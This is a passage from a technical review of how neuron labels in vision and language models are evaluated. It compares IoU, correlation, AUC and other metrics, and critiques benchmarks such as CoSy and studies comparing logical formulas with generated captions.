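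Judging every image is also expensive. Three ratings for each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would cost about $600 per label. Oikarinen and colleagues reduced this to $0.72 by having two people judge 90 images. They favoured images on which the neuron is active and SigLIP gives the concept a high probability, then reweighted the answers to correct for this selection. They also combined the answers with a prior, an estimate of how likely the concept was before anyone looked. In their tests, the resulting correlations were off by 12% to 16% on average.

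The choice of prior greatly affects the score. For 100 neurons of a vision transformer, one-concept labels from Linear Explanations scored an average of 0.151 with the same prior for every image, and 0.238 with a prior from SigLIP. The neurons, labels and human answers were the same in both cases. SigLIP had also helped to choose those labels, so its mistakes may have raised their score.

A model can replace the human raters at much lower cost. SigLIP does this for image neurons. For neurons in language models, a second language model can predict the activations from the caption. The model's errors are likely to be systematic, so adding more images will not average them out.

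The last option, which the CoSy benchmark uses, is to generate images from the caption and count them as containing the concept. Ordinary photographs are counted as not containing it. For the label "dog", some of the photographs will contain dogs, so the concept vector is incomplete. The generated images may also depict the concept badly.

A caption's score therefore also depends on the rater. A correct caption can get a low score because the rater doesn't know what a komondor is, or because the phrase is too vague to apply consistently. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that crowd workers may favour simple descriptions over ones that require expert knowledge. A formula avoids the interpretation problem only if the annotations supply its concept vector.

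### What each metric rewards

Many metrics need yes-or-no values, so the evaluator first sets a threshold for the activations and another, usually 0.5, for the concept probabilities. Let *N* be the number of inputs, *A* the number on which the neuron is active, *C* the number with the concept, and *B* the number with both. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{B}{A} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{B}{C} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2B}{A+C} \qquad \mathrm{IoU} = \frac{B}{A+C-B}$$

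F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. It equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so F1 and IoU rank labels in the same order. Accuracy, in the statistical sense, is the share of inputs on which the neuron and the label agree.

Correlation needs no threshold. For activations *a<sub>i</sub>* and concept values *c<sub>i</sub>*, with averages *ā* and *c̄* and standard deviations *σ<sub>a</sub>* and *σ<sub>c</sub>*, it is

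$$r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \frac{(a_i - \bar a)(c_i - \bar c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

The Pearson correlation between a neuron's activation and the concept value is 1 if the activation rises exactly linearly with the concept value, and 0 if the two have no linear relationship. Cosine similarity is the same calculation without subtracting the averages.

The mean activation difference is the neuron's average activation on inputs with the concept minus its average on the rest. AUC is the probability that a random input that activates the neuron has a higher concept value than a random input that doesn't, with ties counting as half. INVERT's version is the probability that the neuron's activation is higher on a random input with the concept than on a random input without it. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold on the concept value changes.

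The neuron invented earlier to illustrate the formula search shows how much the choice matters. It is active at 100 of 1,000 locations. Suppose two captioners call it "outdoor scenery" and "muddy river", and everyone agrees where these phrases apply. Counting the neuron's activation as 1 where it fires and 0 elsewhere, the scores are:

| | outdoor scenery | muddy river | (water OR river) AND NOT blue |
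|---|---|---|---|
| Locations covered | 600 | 20 | 90 |
| Covered and active | 100 | 19 | 65 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| Precision | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| IoU | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| F1 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Correlation | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| AUC | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Mean activation difference | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

The label "outdoor scenery", which covers more than half the dataset, has the highest recall. "Muddy river" has the highest precision and mean activation difference, although it misses 81 of the 100 active locations. It also scores higher than the formula on INVERT's version of AUC (0.93 against 0.84). The formula scores highest on the remaining metrics, but accuracy is a poor measure here because the neuron is inactive at 900 of the 1,000 locations. Even the label "submarine", which applies nowhere, would have an accuracy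 of 0.90.

### Activation coverage and detection accuracy

Papers on formulas often use other names for precision and recall. La Rosa and colleagues introduced activation coverage, which is recall counted over locations. It measures the share of the neuron's active locations that the formula covers.

Detection accuracy has two meanings. The original version from Makinwa and colleagues, described earlier, counts the images in which the neuron fires anywhere on the concept. La Rosa and colleagues use the name for the share of the concept's locations at which the neuron is active, which is ordinary precision. They also report the image-based version, under the name "samples coverage". The two measures can differ greatly. If ten images each contain 100 locations of water, and the neuron fires at five of them in every image, detection accuracy is 1 by the original definition and 0.05 by the later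 one.

La Rosa and Gilpin report both measures by location for the 512 neurons of a ResNet18 scene classifier. In the highest of five activation ranges, formulas made from human annotations had an average activation coverage of 0.183 and an average detection accuracy of 0.137. On average, the formulas therefore miss more than four fifths of the active locations and also cover many inactive ones. Their average IoU was 0.070, but readers can't tell from that number alone that the formulas make both kinds of error.

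### Deleting true labels and adding false ones

If a label is right, damaging its concept vector should lower its score. Oikarinen and colleagues used this idea to build two tests for metrics. The missing labels test deletes a random half of the places where the concept is marked present, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra labels test randomly adds an equal number of places where the concept is falsely marked present, which imitates a label that is too broad.

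If a neuron fires on 10 of 10,000 images and a label applies to exactly those 10, every metric in the table above gives the label a score of 1. Deleting the label from five of these images lowers recall to 0.5 but leaves precision at 1. The mean activation difference falls only to 0.9995, because those five images are averaged with 9,990 inactive ones. Adding ten false labels to the original ten instead halves precision and leaves recall at 1. AUC falls only to 0.9995, because the false labels cover just 10 of the 9,990 inactive images. In both tests, IoU drops to 0.5, F1 to 0.67 and correlation to 0.71.

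Oikarinen and colleagues ran the tests on real neurons and other units from vision and language models. The table gives the share of units for which the score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1. A metric passed if this share exceeded 90% in both tests, both on these units and on simulated ones that match their concept perfectly.

| Metric | Half the labels deleted | False labels added | Result |
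|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | pass |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | pass |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | pass |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | pass |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | fail |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | fail |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | fail |
| AUC, INVERT's version | 52.8% | 100.0% | fail |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | fail |
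| Correlation, top-and-random sampling | 87.8% | 60.3% | fail |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | fail |

Most failures occur because the neuron fires rarely. On simulated neurons that fire on more than 10% of inputs, every metric except recall passes the extra labels test. But many real units fire far less often, and sparse autoencoder features are designed to.

Real labels may not go wrong at random, since a label that is too broad usually covers related things, such as all dogs instead of one breed. Oikarinen and colleagues tested this kind of error by replacing ImageNet classes with broader or narrower categories from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy. They describe the results as essentially identical, which is true of the verdicts, but some of the numbers changed a lot. For example, AUC fell for 52% of neurons with the broader categories, compared with 17% with random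 false labels.

The random additions matter more for formulas. Adding a random false label nearly always lowers IoU, but a formula search picks concepts that happen to overlap with the neuron's mask. IoU can therefore pass the test and still give needlessly long formulas higher scores.

Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the metrics on units whose concept is already known, mostly output neurons of classifiers. They scored every pairing of a neuron with a candidate label and measured how consistently the correct pairings scored highest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation averaged 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, IoU and F1 0.81, and recall 0.67. Correlation probably does better than IoU because it uses the full range of activations. Hidden neurons may behave differently from output neurons, so this ranking is less certain than the results of the two tests.

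Cosine similarity is sensitive to constant shifts in the activations, a flaw that neither test detects. Adding 1 to every activation in one network lowered cosine similarity's score on a comparison of this kind from 0.90 to 0.04, while the other metrics' scores stayed the same. Such a shift is functionally unimportant because the next layer can cancel it. Pearson correlation is therefore the safer choice when activations are continuous.

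### Why rating the top images measures only recall

When raters see only the images that activate a neuron most, they fill in the concept vector only where the neuron fires. Their answers are enough to calculate only *B/A*, the share of active images that show the concept. Calculating precision also requires *C*, the number of images in the whole dataset that show the concept, which nobody has counted.

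For the invented neuron, raters who saw only active locations would accept "outdoor scenery" every time and the formula 65% of the time. They would never see the 500 locations where there is outdoor scenery but the neuron is inactive. In practice, raters may mark down a vague label without being told to, especially if they see a more specific one next to it, but the score would then reflect their taste in descriptions rather than evidence about the neuron.

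This affects several results described earlier, including the ratings of Network Dissection's labels and the comparison in which raters preferred Describe-and-Dissect to CLIP-Dissect. The ratings are good evidence against a label that doesn't fit the top images, but weak evidence for one that does. Researchers use them mainly because they are cheap to collect.

Top-and-random sampling, which is common in work on language models, is meant to fix this by adding randomly chosen inputs, usually as many as there are top ones. It helps little if the concept is rare, because a few dozen random inputs will seldom include any where an over-broad label is wrong. On simulated neurons that fire on 10% of inputs, adding false labels lowered the top-and-random correlation in 93% of trials. This fell to 23% for neurons that fire on 1% of inputs and 3% for those that fire on 0.1%. Oikarinen and colleagues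 think this explains why Huang and colleagues found low F1 scores for captions that had done very well on top-and-random correlation.

It is better either to oversample the active inputs and then reweight the answers, as in the crowd-sourcing study, or to measure recall and precision separately and combine them. Huang and colleagues took the second approach, testing precision on newly generated text and recall on existing text.

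### Scoring on data that did not produce the label

A labelling method picks the label that best fits its data, and part of that fit is luck. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore recommend scoring a label on data that was not used to make it.

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculated how large the lucky part can be. They compare a label's measured score with its true score, the one it would get on unlimited data of the same kind. If a method chooses among *K* candidate labels using *n* independent inputs, then with probability at least 1 − *δ* the following holds for all the candidates at once:

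$$|\text{measured accuracy} - \text{true accuracy}| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The same expression applies to IoU if *n* counts only the inputs on which the neuron is active or the concept is present. With 1,000 such inputs and a *δ* of 0.05, the limit is 0.07 for a choice among Mu and Andreas's 1,105 single concepts and 0.12 for a choice among their 12 billion formulas of up to three concepts. Having 11 million times as many candidates raises the limit by only about 60% because *K* appears inside a logarithm. Both limits are larger than the average IoU of 0.059 for their single-concept labels. The real gap is probably much smaller than these worst-case limits, but we cannot rule out from this calculation that much of a low IoU is due to chance.

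The inputs also have to be independent. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are not, so the number of images is a better guide to *n* than the much larger number of pixels.

Rare concepts need the most data. In simulations with a concept present in 0.1% of inputs, Yan and colleagues found much larger errors for precision (which they call recall) and INVERT's version of AUC than for IoU. With 10,000 images, only ten would contain the concept, so the precision estimate would depend on those ten. Makinwa and colleagues kept every concept with at least five examples, so a search could add a concept to a formula because the neuron happened to fire on a few pictures. This would barely change the IoU, but it could mislead someone reading the formula.

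Published scores for formulas are generally computed on the same data that the search used to find the formulas. Mu and Andreas report the highest IoU that their search found on the probing dataset. For their language model, they used the validation set of a standard collection of sentence pairs. The network had not trained on those pairs, but the search fitted the formulas to them. La Rosa and colleagues follow the same procedure for each activation range. Detection accuracy can be used to check IoU, but Makinwa and colleagues also computed it on the images that the search had used.

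The correlation of 0.140 for three-concept formulas on ResNet-50 is an exception. Oikarinen and colleagues scored formulas made with Broden on ImageNet images. Most of the competing labels had been made from the same ImageNet images used to score them, so the test was harder for the formulas. Changing datasets also put the formulas at a disadvantage that splitting a single dataset would not, because Broden's vocabulary has gaps.

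Resampling can show how much a label depends on the particular images. Yan and colleagues created 100 new datasets by sampling the original with replacement, and relabelled the neurons of a ResNet-50 for each one. Network Dissection's labels were more stable than CLIP-Dissect's, which included odd choices such as "fostering" and "bibliographic". Yan and colleagues suggest that Network Dissection benefits from using the location of the activations. They also propose reporting a set of likely labels instead of one, and prove a lower limit on the probability that the set contains the right label. The proof assumes that the right label is on the list of candidates, so it doesn't cover neurons whose right label is missing, such as the one that seems to detect vertical rails.

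Formulas would be easy to test on held-out images. One could search for a formula on half of the annotated images and compute its IoU on the other half, without annotating any more images. On the second half, a ten-concept formula can score lower than a single concept, so a higher score there would be evidence that the extra concepts describe the neuron.

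## What direct comparisons of formulas and captions show

In the first study to score formulas and captions on the same neurons, formulas did far worse than MILAN's captions. That study compared each label with a person's description. In a 2025 study that compared each label with the neuron's activations instead, the same kind of formula did better than MILAN.

### Agreement with human descriptions

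Hernandez and colleagues made the first comparison. They tested MILAN on four image classifiers, each time leaving the tested classifier out of MILAN's training. For the same neurons, they ran the public code for Network Dissection and for Mu and Andreas's formula search with its default settings. They compared every label with the human descriptions using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning.

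| Network | Formulas | Single concepts | MILAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| ResNet152, Places365 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.31 |

The formulas' scores are suspiciously low. If Hernandez and colleagues rescaled BERTScore in the usual way, a score of 0.01 is about what two random sentences would get. Many of the formulas must contain at least one sensible noun, so they ought to score higher.

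Part of the explanation is that BERTScore treats a formula's operators as ordinary words. Suppose a person described a neuron as "water", and the search returned "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". BERTScore matches each word of the label to the closest word in the description. Say the similarities to "water" are 0.9 for "water", 0.6 for "river", 0.4 for "blue" and 0.2 for each of the three operators. Ignoring the brackets, the label's average is 0.42, and its final score is 0.57. The label "water" would score 0.9. In the invented example used earlier for the formula search, the formula had an IoU of 0.52 and "water" had 0.29, so BERTScore would rank the two labels in the wrong order. A description such as "blue water" would probably raise the formula's score, although the formula excludes blue.

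Hernandez and colleagues give two reasons why single concepts beat formulas. The version of Network Dissection they ran gets its masks from several segmentation models, which together cover many concepts, whereas the formula search uses a fixed set of annotations with a smaller vocabulary. They also say the search tends to produce complex formulas, with up to two operators, which lowers BERTScore precision. Both reasons are plausible, but the table doesn't separate their effects. Running the formula search with a maximum length of one would have shown the effect of the vocabulary, and rewriting each formula as an English phrase before scoring would have shown the effect of the syntax.

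The test also favours MILAN for reasons other than syntax. The human descriptions are based on the same 15 images that MILAN receives, while a formula has to fit the neuron's mask over a whole dataset. MILAN was also trained on thousands of descriptions written under the same instructions, so it could reproduce their usual style. The result shows that MILAN's captions are closer than formulas to what a person would write after looking at the top images, which matters for searching labels by keyword, but it is almost no evidence of which label better predicts when the neuron fires.

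### Testing labels on generated images

*CoSy*, a benchmark that Laura Kopf and colleagues published in 2024, replaces the human description with the neuron's own response. It has three steps:

1. Give the label to an image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, and make 50 pictures. The prompt for object classifiers is "realistic photo of a close up of" followed by the label.
2. Run these pictures through the network together with a control set of ordinary photographs, and record the neuron's average activation on each.
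3. Compare the activations on the two sets.

CoSy makes this comparison with two scores. The first, INVERT's version of AUC, is here the probability that a random generated picture activates the neuron more than a random control photograph, so guessing gives 0.5. The second, the mean activation difference (MAD), is the neuron's mean activation on the generated pictures minus its mean on the control photographs, divided by the standard deviation of the control activations.

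Kopf and colleagues sanity-checked CoSy on 50 output neurons in each of four ImageNet classifiers, where the right label is the class name. The right names had average AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99, and random class names had 0.44 to 0.49. The average MAD was between 6.5 and 13.1 for the right names and close to 0 for random ones. CoSy can therefore distinguish right labels from completely wrong ones, but the check doesn't show whether it can detect labels that are slightly too narrow or too broad, which is the more common problem with hidden neurons.

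The main benchmark covers 50 random neurons from the second-to-last layer of each of six networks:

| Network | MILAN, AUC | CLIP-Dissect, AUC | INVERT, AUC | MILAN, MAD | CLIP-Dissect, MAD | INVERT, MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 3.85 | 3.23 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 | −0.08 | 4.98 | 4.62 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.12 | 1.29 | 1.67 |
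| DINO ViT-S/8, ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.37 | 4.59 | 2.70 |
| DenseNet161, Places365 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.44 | 2.52 | 2.21 |
| ResNet50, Places365 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 1.11 | 3.73 | 3.54 |

INVERT has the highest AUC on four of the six networks, but it chooses its labels by maximising AUC, which Kopf and colleagues acknowledge may bias the result. On three of those four, it leads CLIP-Dissect by only 0.01 to 0.03, about what chance could produce with 50 neurons. CLIP-Dissect is ahead on five of the six networks when measured by MAD, which neither method optimises.

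INVERT can build formulas with AND, OR and NOT, but for the benchmark in this table Kopf and colleagues set its maximum formula length to one, so every INVERT label is a single name from the dataset's own list. They describe Network Dissection and Mu and Andreas's search but didn't score either. The benchmark therefore contains no labels with logical operators and none based on concept masks.

FALCON appears only in a separate study of ResNet18, which covers layers 1 to 4 and the output layer. FALCON and MILAN both scored lower there than INVERT and CLIP-Dissect. FALCON normally filters out most neurons, and with its usual settings it labelled fewer than 50. Kopf and colleagues switched off this filter to compare all the methods on random neurons. This was reasonable for the benchmark, but it means that many of FALCON's labels were for neurons it was designed to skip.

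MILAN's poor results are harder to interpret. Its captions include "white areas", "similar patterns" and even "nothing", and Kopf and colleagues think the image generator's difficulty with such phrases contributed a lot to the low scores. They also argue that a label people can't picture isn't a good explanation. That is a fair criticism of "nothing" but not of "the top boundaries of horizontal objects", which a person can easily check for in a photograph but the generator may be unable to draw. CoSy favours labels that name a familiar object, whichever method produced them.

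CoSy would also have trouble with longer formulas. Suppose half of the pictures for "cradle OR fire escape" showed cradles and half showed fire escapes. Both of CoSy's scores are averages over the generated pictures, so the formula's score would be halfway between the scores of its two concepts. If "fire escape" had an AUC of 0.9 and "cradle" had 0.8, the formula would get 0.85. An OR formula can never score higher than its higher-scoring concept, even if it covers twice as much of what the neuron responds to. A caption that joins two things, such as "dog faces and cupcakes", would have the same problem. This happens for the same reason that both scores fail the sanity tests, which is that neither score penalizes a label for being too narrow.

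### One activation-based score for both

Oikarinen and colleagues came closest to a fair comparison in their work on crowd-sourced evaluation. Before paying any raters, they automatically scored labels from methods including Mu and Andreas's formulas, INVERT's formulas and four captioning methods. They used SigLIP to estimate how well each label applied to each ImageNet validation image, then scored the label by the correlation between these estimates and the neuron's activations. They tested a late layer of ResNet-50 and a late layer of a vision transformer, both trained on ImageNet.

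| Method | Source of the words | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection, one concept | Broden | 0.124 | 0.034 |
| Mu and Andreas, up to three concepts | Broden | 0.140 | 0.047 |
| INVERT, one concept | ImageNet classes and broader categories | 0.187 | 0.134 |
| INVERT, several concepts | ImageNet classes and broader categories | 0.234 | 0.110 |
| MILAN | free text | 0.092 | 0.019 |
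| Describe-and-Dissect | free text | 0.153 | 0.105 |
| MAIA | free text | 0.140 | 0.150 |
| CLIP-Dissect | a word list | 0.190 | 0.185 |

On ResNet-50, Mu and Andreas's formulas beat MILAN, the reverse of the BERTScore result. They tie with MAIA and fall slightly behind Describe-and-Dissect. INVERT's longer formulas beat all four captioning methods. The gap between the two kinds of formula is 0.094, compared with 0.013 between Mu and Andreas's formulas and Describe-and-Dissect. Both kinds use the same logical operators, but INVERT's can name the animal species and household objects that an ImageNet classifier is trained to recognise. INVERT also searches with a different score, so the vocabulary may not explain the whole gap. Still, vocabulary seems to matter more here than whether the label is a formula or a phrase.

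The transformer results are less useful for judging the methods that need an activation map. These neurons have one value per image, so Oikarinen and colleagues copied that value to every position before running Network Dissection, the formula search and MILAN. They warn that this isn't how the methods are meant to work. INVERT doesn't need a map, but its longer formulas scored lower on the transformer than its single concepts. This can happen because INVERT adds a concept if it raises AUC, which doesn't guarantee a higher correlation.

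Several features of this comparison favour one side or the other. A formula with three concepts has more chances to fit than a single word. Oikarinen and colleagues count every caption as one concept, though a phrase like "dog faces and cupcakes" contains two. The score uses whole images, so formulas gain nothing from matching the place where the neuron fires. Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of networks also hurts Mu and Andreas's formulas. They think methods based on Broden might do better on lower layers or on classifiers trained on Places365, where Mu and Andreas originally tested theirs.

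SigLIP may also be better at applying a plain noun than a long phrase. The crowd-sourced study, in which people decided where each label applied, provides weak evidence for this. When their answers were combined without using SigLIP, the average correlation for ResNet-50 was 0.158 for Describe-and-Dissect, 0.150 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.126 for INVERT's single concepts. Describe-and-Dissect had scored lowest of the three in the automatic test. But this may be noise, because it also scored lowest when people rated labels for the transformer.

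Human raters scored only one-concept labels and captions. The study left out longer formulas because raters would have had to judge each concept in them, and left out the methods based on Broden because they had scored too low in the automatic test. Averaged over both networks and both ways of combining the answers, INVERT's single class names, picked from a fixed list, scored 0.122. This was about the same as the captions from two more elaborate methods, MAIA (0.125) and Describe-and-Dissect (0.120). The study did not test how people would score a formula with an operator in it.

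### Giving both methods the same annotations

A logical search and a language model can also start from the same data. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods for Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024) labels the 64 neurons in a late layer of a classifier for ten kinds of scene. Its method, Concept Induction, compares images that activate a neuron to at least 80% of its maximum with images that activate it to at most 20%. It searches a hierarchy of about two million Wikipedia categories for an expression that is true of the first group and false of the second. Some labels join two concepts with AND, such as "footboard AND chain". The method uses only a list of the objects in each image, not their locations.

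Dalal and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same lists of objects, with fewer of the inactive images, and asked what set the two groups apart. They also ran CLIP-Dissect with its usual word list. To test a label, they downloaded up to about 200 pictures from a Google image search for it. They counted the label as confirmed if at least 80% of one batch of pictures activated the neuron. They tested whether the neuron responded more strongly to the remaining pictures than to pictures for other labels.

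| | Concept Induction | CLIP-Dissect | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons with a confirmed label | 20 | 8 | 27 |
| Neurons that also passed the second test | 19 | 8 | 25 |
| Different labels among these | 19 | 5 | 12 |

Dalal and colleagues conclude that Concept Induction did best because it produced the largest number of distinct labels, but GPT-4 successfully labelled the most neurons. Counting distinct labels penalises a method for giving two neurons the same label, even if both respond to the same thing. Repetition can also be a sign of vague labels, so neither count is obviously right.

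The 80% rule confirms labels too easily for all three methods, because it ignores how often the neuron fires on other pictures. One neuron labelled "cross walk" fired on 89% of the pictures of crosswalks, but also on 29% of the pictures for other labels. If a neuron fired on nearly every picture, any label would pass. The second test removes the worst cases, but it only requires the response to be reliably stronger, even if the difference is tiny. Neither test penalises a label for missing most of what the neuron responds to.

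Dalal and colleagues also trained classifiers to detect each label's concept from the activity of the whole layer. Average accuracy was 91.5% for Concept Induction's 69 concepts and 91.6% for CLIP-Dissect's 22. They then compared Concept Induction's best 22 concepts, which averaged 96.0%, with all 22 from CLIP-Dissect. This is unfair because picking the best third of any list raises its average. Neither comparison can show whether a label fits the neuron it was written for, because the classifiers use all 64 neurons in the layer.

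### Changing only the language of the label

The studies so far change the vocabulary, data and search method along with the form of the label. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) kept almost everything except the form the same. They labelled sparse autoencoder features from two language models, GPT-2 and Gemma-2. GPT-4o-mini wrote the labels in both ordinary English and a restricted notation, then scored both kinds.

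The notation has symbols for an exact string, for all forms of a word and for a category such as "political title". A label can put these in sequence, offer alternatives, make a part optional or limit the whole to a context such as politics. The notation has fixed rules for combining concepts, as a formula does, but it has no NOT. Unlike the concepts in Mu and Andreas's formulas, these have no annotated masks, so a model or a person still has to decide what counts as a political title.

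Boggust and colleagues found that the restricted labels were about as accurate as the English ones. They tested whether the restricted labels were at most 5% worse, and could establish this for all three sets of features on one measure, which checks whether text written to fit the label activates the feature. On each of two other measures, they could establish it for only one set. The restricted labels had a median length of 41 characters, compared with 139 and 55 for two English versions. When the model labelled the same feature again from different examples, it gave the identical restricted label 33.6% of the time, compared with 0% and 12.2% for the English versions. Some of this consistency arises because the notation has fewer ways to write the same thing.

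Boggust and colleagues also tested readability directly by giving 24 AI experts a label and asking for three phrases that would activate the feature and one that would narrowly fail to. They scored each answer by the gap between the feature's highest response to the three phrases and its response to the near miss. Readers of the restricted labels did as well or better, on average, for 9 of the 12 features.

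For a feature that fires on times followed by "p.m.", everyone who saw the restricted label included "p.m." in their phrases, but one reader of the English label took it to mean any time in the evening. The English label worked better for a feature that fires on days of the week within full sentences. The restricted label named only the category, so many people wrote just "Monday", which activated the feature weakly.

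Twelve features are too few to settle the matter, and Boggust and colleagues chose features for which both labels were already accurate. The result also covers only text, where an exact string is often the right label. But it goes against the common assumption that people find formal labels harder to use than English ones. Participants asked more questions about how to read the English labels than the formal ones.

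### Whether the two kinds can be compared at all

La Rosa and Gilpin think such comparisons are mostly irrelevant. In their view, formulas based on masks measure spatial alignment, or whether the neuron fires in the same places as the concept. Most other labelling methods estimate a correlation between a concept's presence and the neuron's activation. Because those methods can't measure alignment, researchers have treated the two families as "complementary rather than competing", and there is no established protocol for comparing them. La Rosa and Gilpin therefore left captioning methods out of their experiments, and their user study compares only formulas made from different masks.

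Oikarinen and Weng also called the two approaches complementary, though in a different sense, when they left formulas out of their tests of CLIP-Dissect. They noted that CLIP-Dissect's words could be combined with logical operators, and that the formula search was at least 200 times slower.

Alignment and correlation are different scores, as the earlier example of a neuron that fires on one wheel of every bus shows, but either can be computed for either kind of label. The formulas in Oikarinen and colleagues' table have correlation scores, although Mu and Andreas chose them for their IoU. Similarly, a caption's IoU can be computed once someone marks where the caption applies.

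La Rosa and Gilpin's method contains most of what the second conversion needs. They use CAT-Seg, a segmentation model that accepts any list of phrases and assigns every pixel to the phrase that fits it best. For the highest activation range of a scene classifier, formulas built on CAT-Seg's masks had a mean IoU of 0.079, compared with 0.070 for formulas built on human annotations. For the lowest range, the figures were 0.212 and 0.219. So masks from a model seem good enough for the same kind of search, at least for ordinary concepts.

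Captions would be harder because each pixel goes to exactly one phrase, so a caption's mask depends on the other phrases in the list. If "muddy river" were the only phrase, its mask would cover every image completely, but adding "brown water" to the list might remove half of its pixels. A comparison would therefore need the same fixed list of alternatives for every caption. A segmentation model may also fail on a relation such as "the area on top of the line", in which case people would have to draw the mask.

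La Rosa and Gilpin are right that such a comparison needs substantial adaptation. It also needs the same source of annotations for formulas and captions. If formulas kept their human annotations while a model drew the masks for captions, the model's mistakes would count against only the captions.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies scores captions and formulas of several concepts by location. Nor does any of them score Mu and Andreas's formulas and captions against the activations of the same scene classifier. A study that did would look something like this:

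1. Pick random neurons from a Places365 classifier, whose concepts Broden covers well, and from an ImageNet classifier, whose concepts it covers badly.
2. Divide the annotated images in half. Using only the first half, give each neuron its best single concept, a three-concept formula and captions from MILAN and a more recent captioner.
3. Ask a person to write a short reading of each formula after looking at the images, like Mu and Andreas's "vertical rails".
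4. On the second half, have raters mark where each concept or phrase applies, without telling them which method it came from. A program then combines the concepts of each formula.
5. Report the correlation across images and the IoU across locations, with precision and recall for both.
6. Show other people only the label, and ask which new images will activate the neuron.

At the $0.72 per label that Oikarinen and colleagues paid, rating one caption and the three concepts of one formula for each of 100 neurons would cost $288 with whole images, and more if raters had to mark regions.

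A comparison should also use the best available formulas. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* reports that, in a test on DenseNet, beam search missed the best formula for 33% of neurons in the highest activation range. The paper's own search is guaranteed to find the best formula, but on the largest set of concepts it took 1.6 to 2.1 hours per neuron, depending on the network.

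The human readings would probably be the most informative part, because they describe the same neurons as the formulas but aren't limited to Broden's vocabulary. If "vertical rails" predicts a neuron's response to new pictures better than "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", the formula search found the right examples but Broden had no label for what they share. If the formula predicts better, the researchers saw a pattern that the neuron doesn't detect.

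## Labelling neurons in language models

Most of the labels so far describe neurons in image networks, where a mask marks part of a picture. In text, a mask marks sentences or smaller units instead of pixels. For a model that makes one decision about a whole sentence, each sentence counts as a single location. A language model such as GPT-2 processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each neuron has an activation for every token.

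Logical formulas are easier to use with text than with images in one respect, because a program can check whether a sentence contains "man" or a plural noun. For the images in Broden, people had to outline objects such as ponds by hand.

### Formulas made of words

Mu and Andreas applied their formula search to a model for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it or does neither. The model was trained on SNLI, a collection of 570,000 sentence pairs. It turns each sentence into a vector, combines the two vectors and passes the result through two layers of 1,024 neurons. Mu and Andreas labelled the second of these layers, which feeds directly into the final classification.

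Each neuron in this layer has one activation per sentence pair, so its activation mask is simply the list of pairs on which it fires. The probing dataset was 10,000 pairs, and Mu and Andreas skipped neurons that fired on fewer than 500 of them. They used three kinds of concept:

- **Words.** Each of the 2,000 most common words gives two concepts, one for its presence in the premise and one for its presence in the hypothesis.
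- **Parts of speech.** Tags such as "adjective" or "plural noun", which a program assigns, also give two concepts each.
- **Word overlap.** Four concepts state that the two sentences share more than 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of their different words.

The beam search was the same as for images, with one extra operator, NEIGHBORS. It replaces a word with the five words closest to it in GloVe, a published set of word vectors, and joins them with OR. One neuron's formula combines the neighbours of "couch" with "inside", "home", "indoors" and "eating", all in the hypothesis, and has an IoU of 0.202.

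Unit 870 shows what such formulas are like. With P for the premise and H for the hypothesis, its formula is:

(((P:man AND NOT H:man) OR H:eating) AND NOT P:woman) OR H:dancing

Mu and Andreas call the neuron "gender-sensitive". Its connections to the output raise the model's score for "contradiction" and lower the score for "entailment". This is presumably a shortcut. If the premise describes a man and the hypothesis doesn't, the hypothesis may well describe a woman, and then the two sentences often conflict.

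The formula has an IoU of only 0.123, and the paper's examples show one reason. In one pair that strongly activates the neuron, a man works with flowers in the premise and women do so in the hypothesis, so the formula is true. In the other, "a guy" points at a blackberry in the premise and a woman tears down a display in the hypothesis. The formula is false here, because "guy" is not the word "man" and nobody is eating or dancing, but the neuron still fires. The formula is also true of "A man is reading" and "A person is reading", where there is no conflict of gender. Testing the neuron on pairs like this would help to decide between the formula and the interpretation "gender-sensitive".

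Unit 473 has a much higher IoU, 0.586, yet Mu and Andreas call its role unclear. Its formula requires a noun in the premise and excludes "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody" from the hypothesis. Suppose 95% of pairs satisfy the formula and the neuron fires on 60% of pairs, independently of the formula. Both would then hold for 57% of pairs and at least one for 98%, giving an IoU of 0.58. So the high score may only mean that the neuron fires often. In the image model, by contrast, every mask covers 0.5% of locations, so a label that applied everywhere would have an IoU of 0.005.

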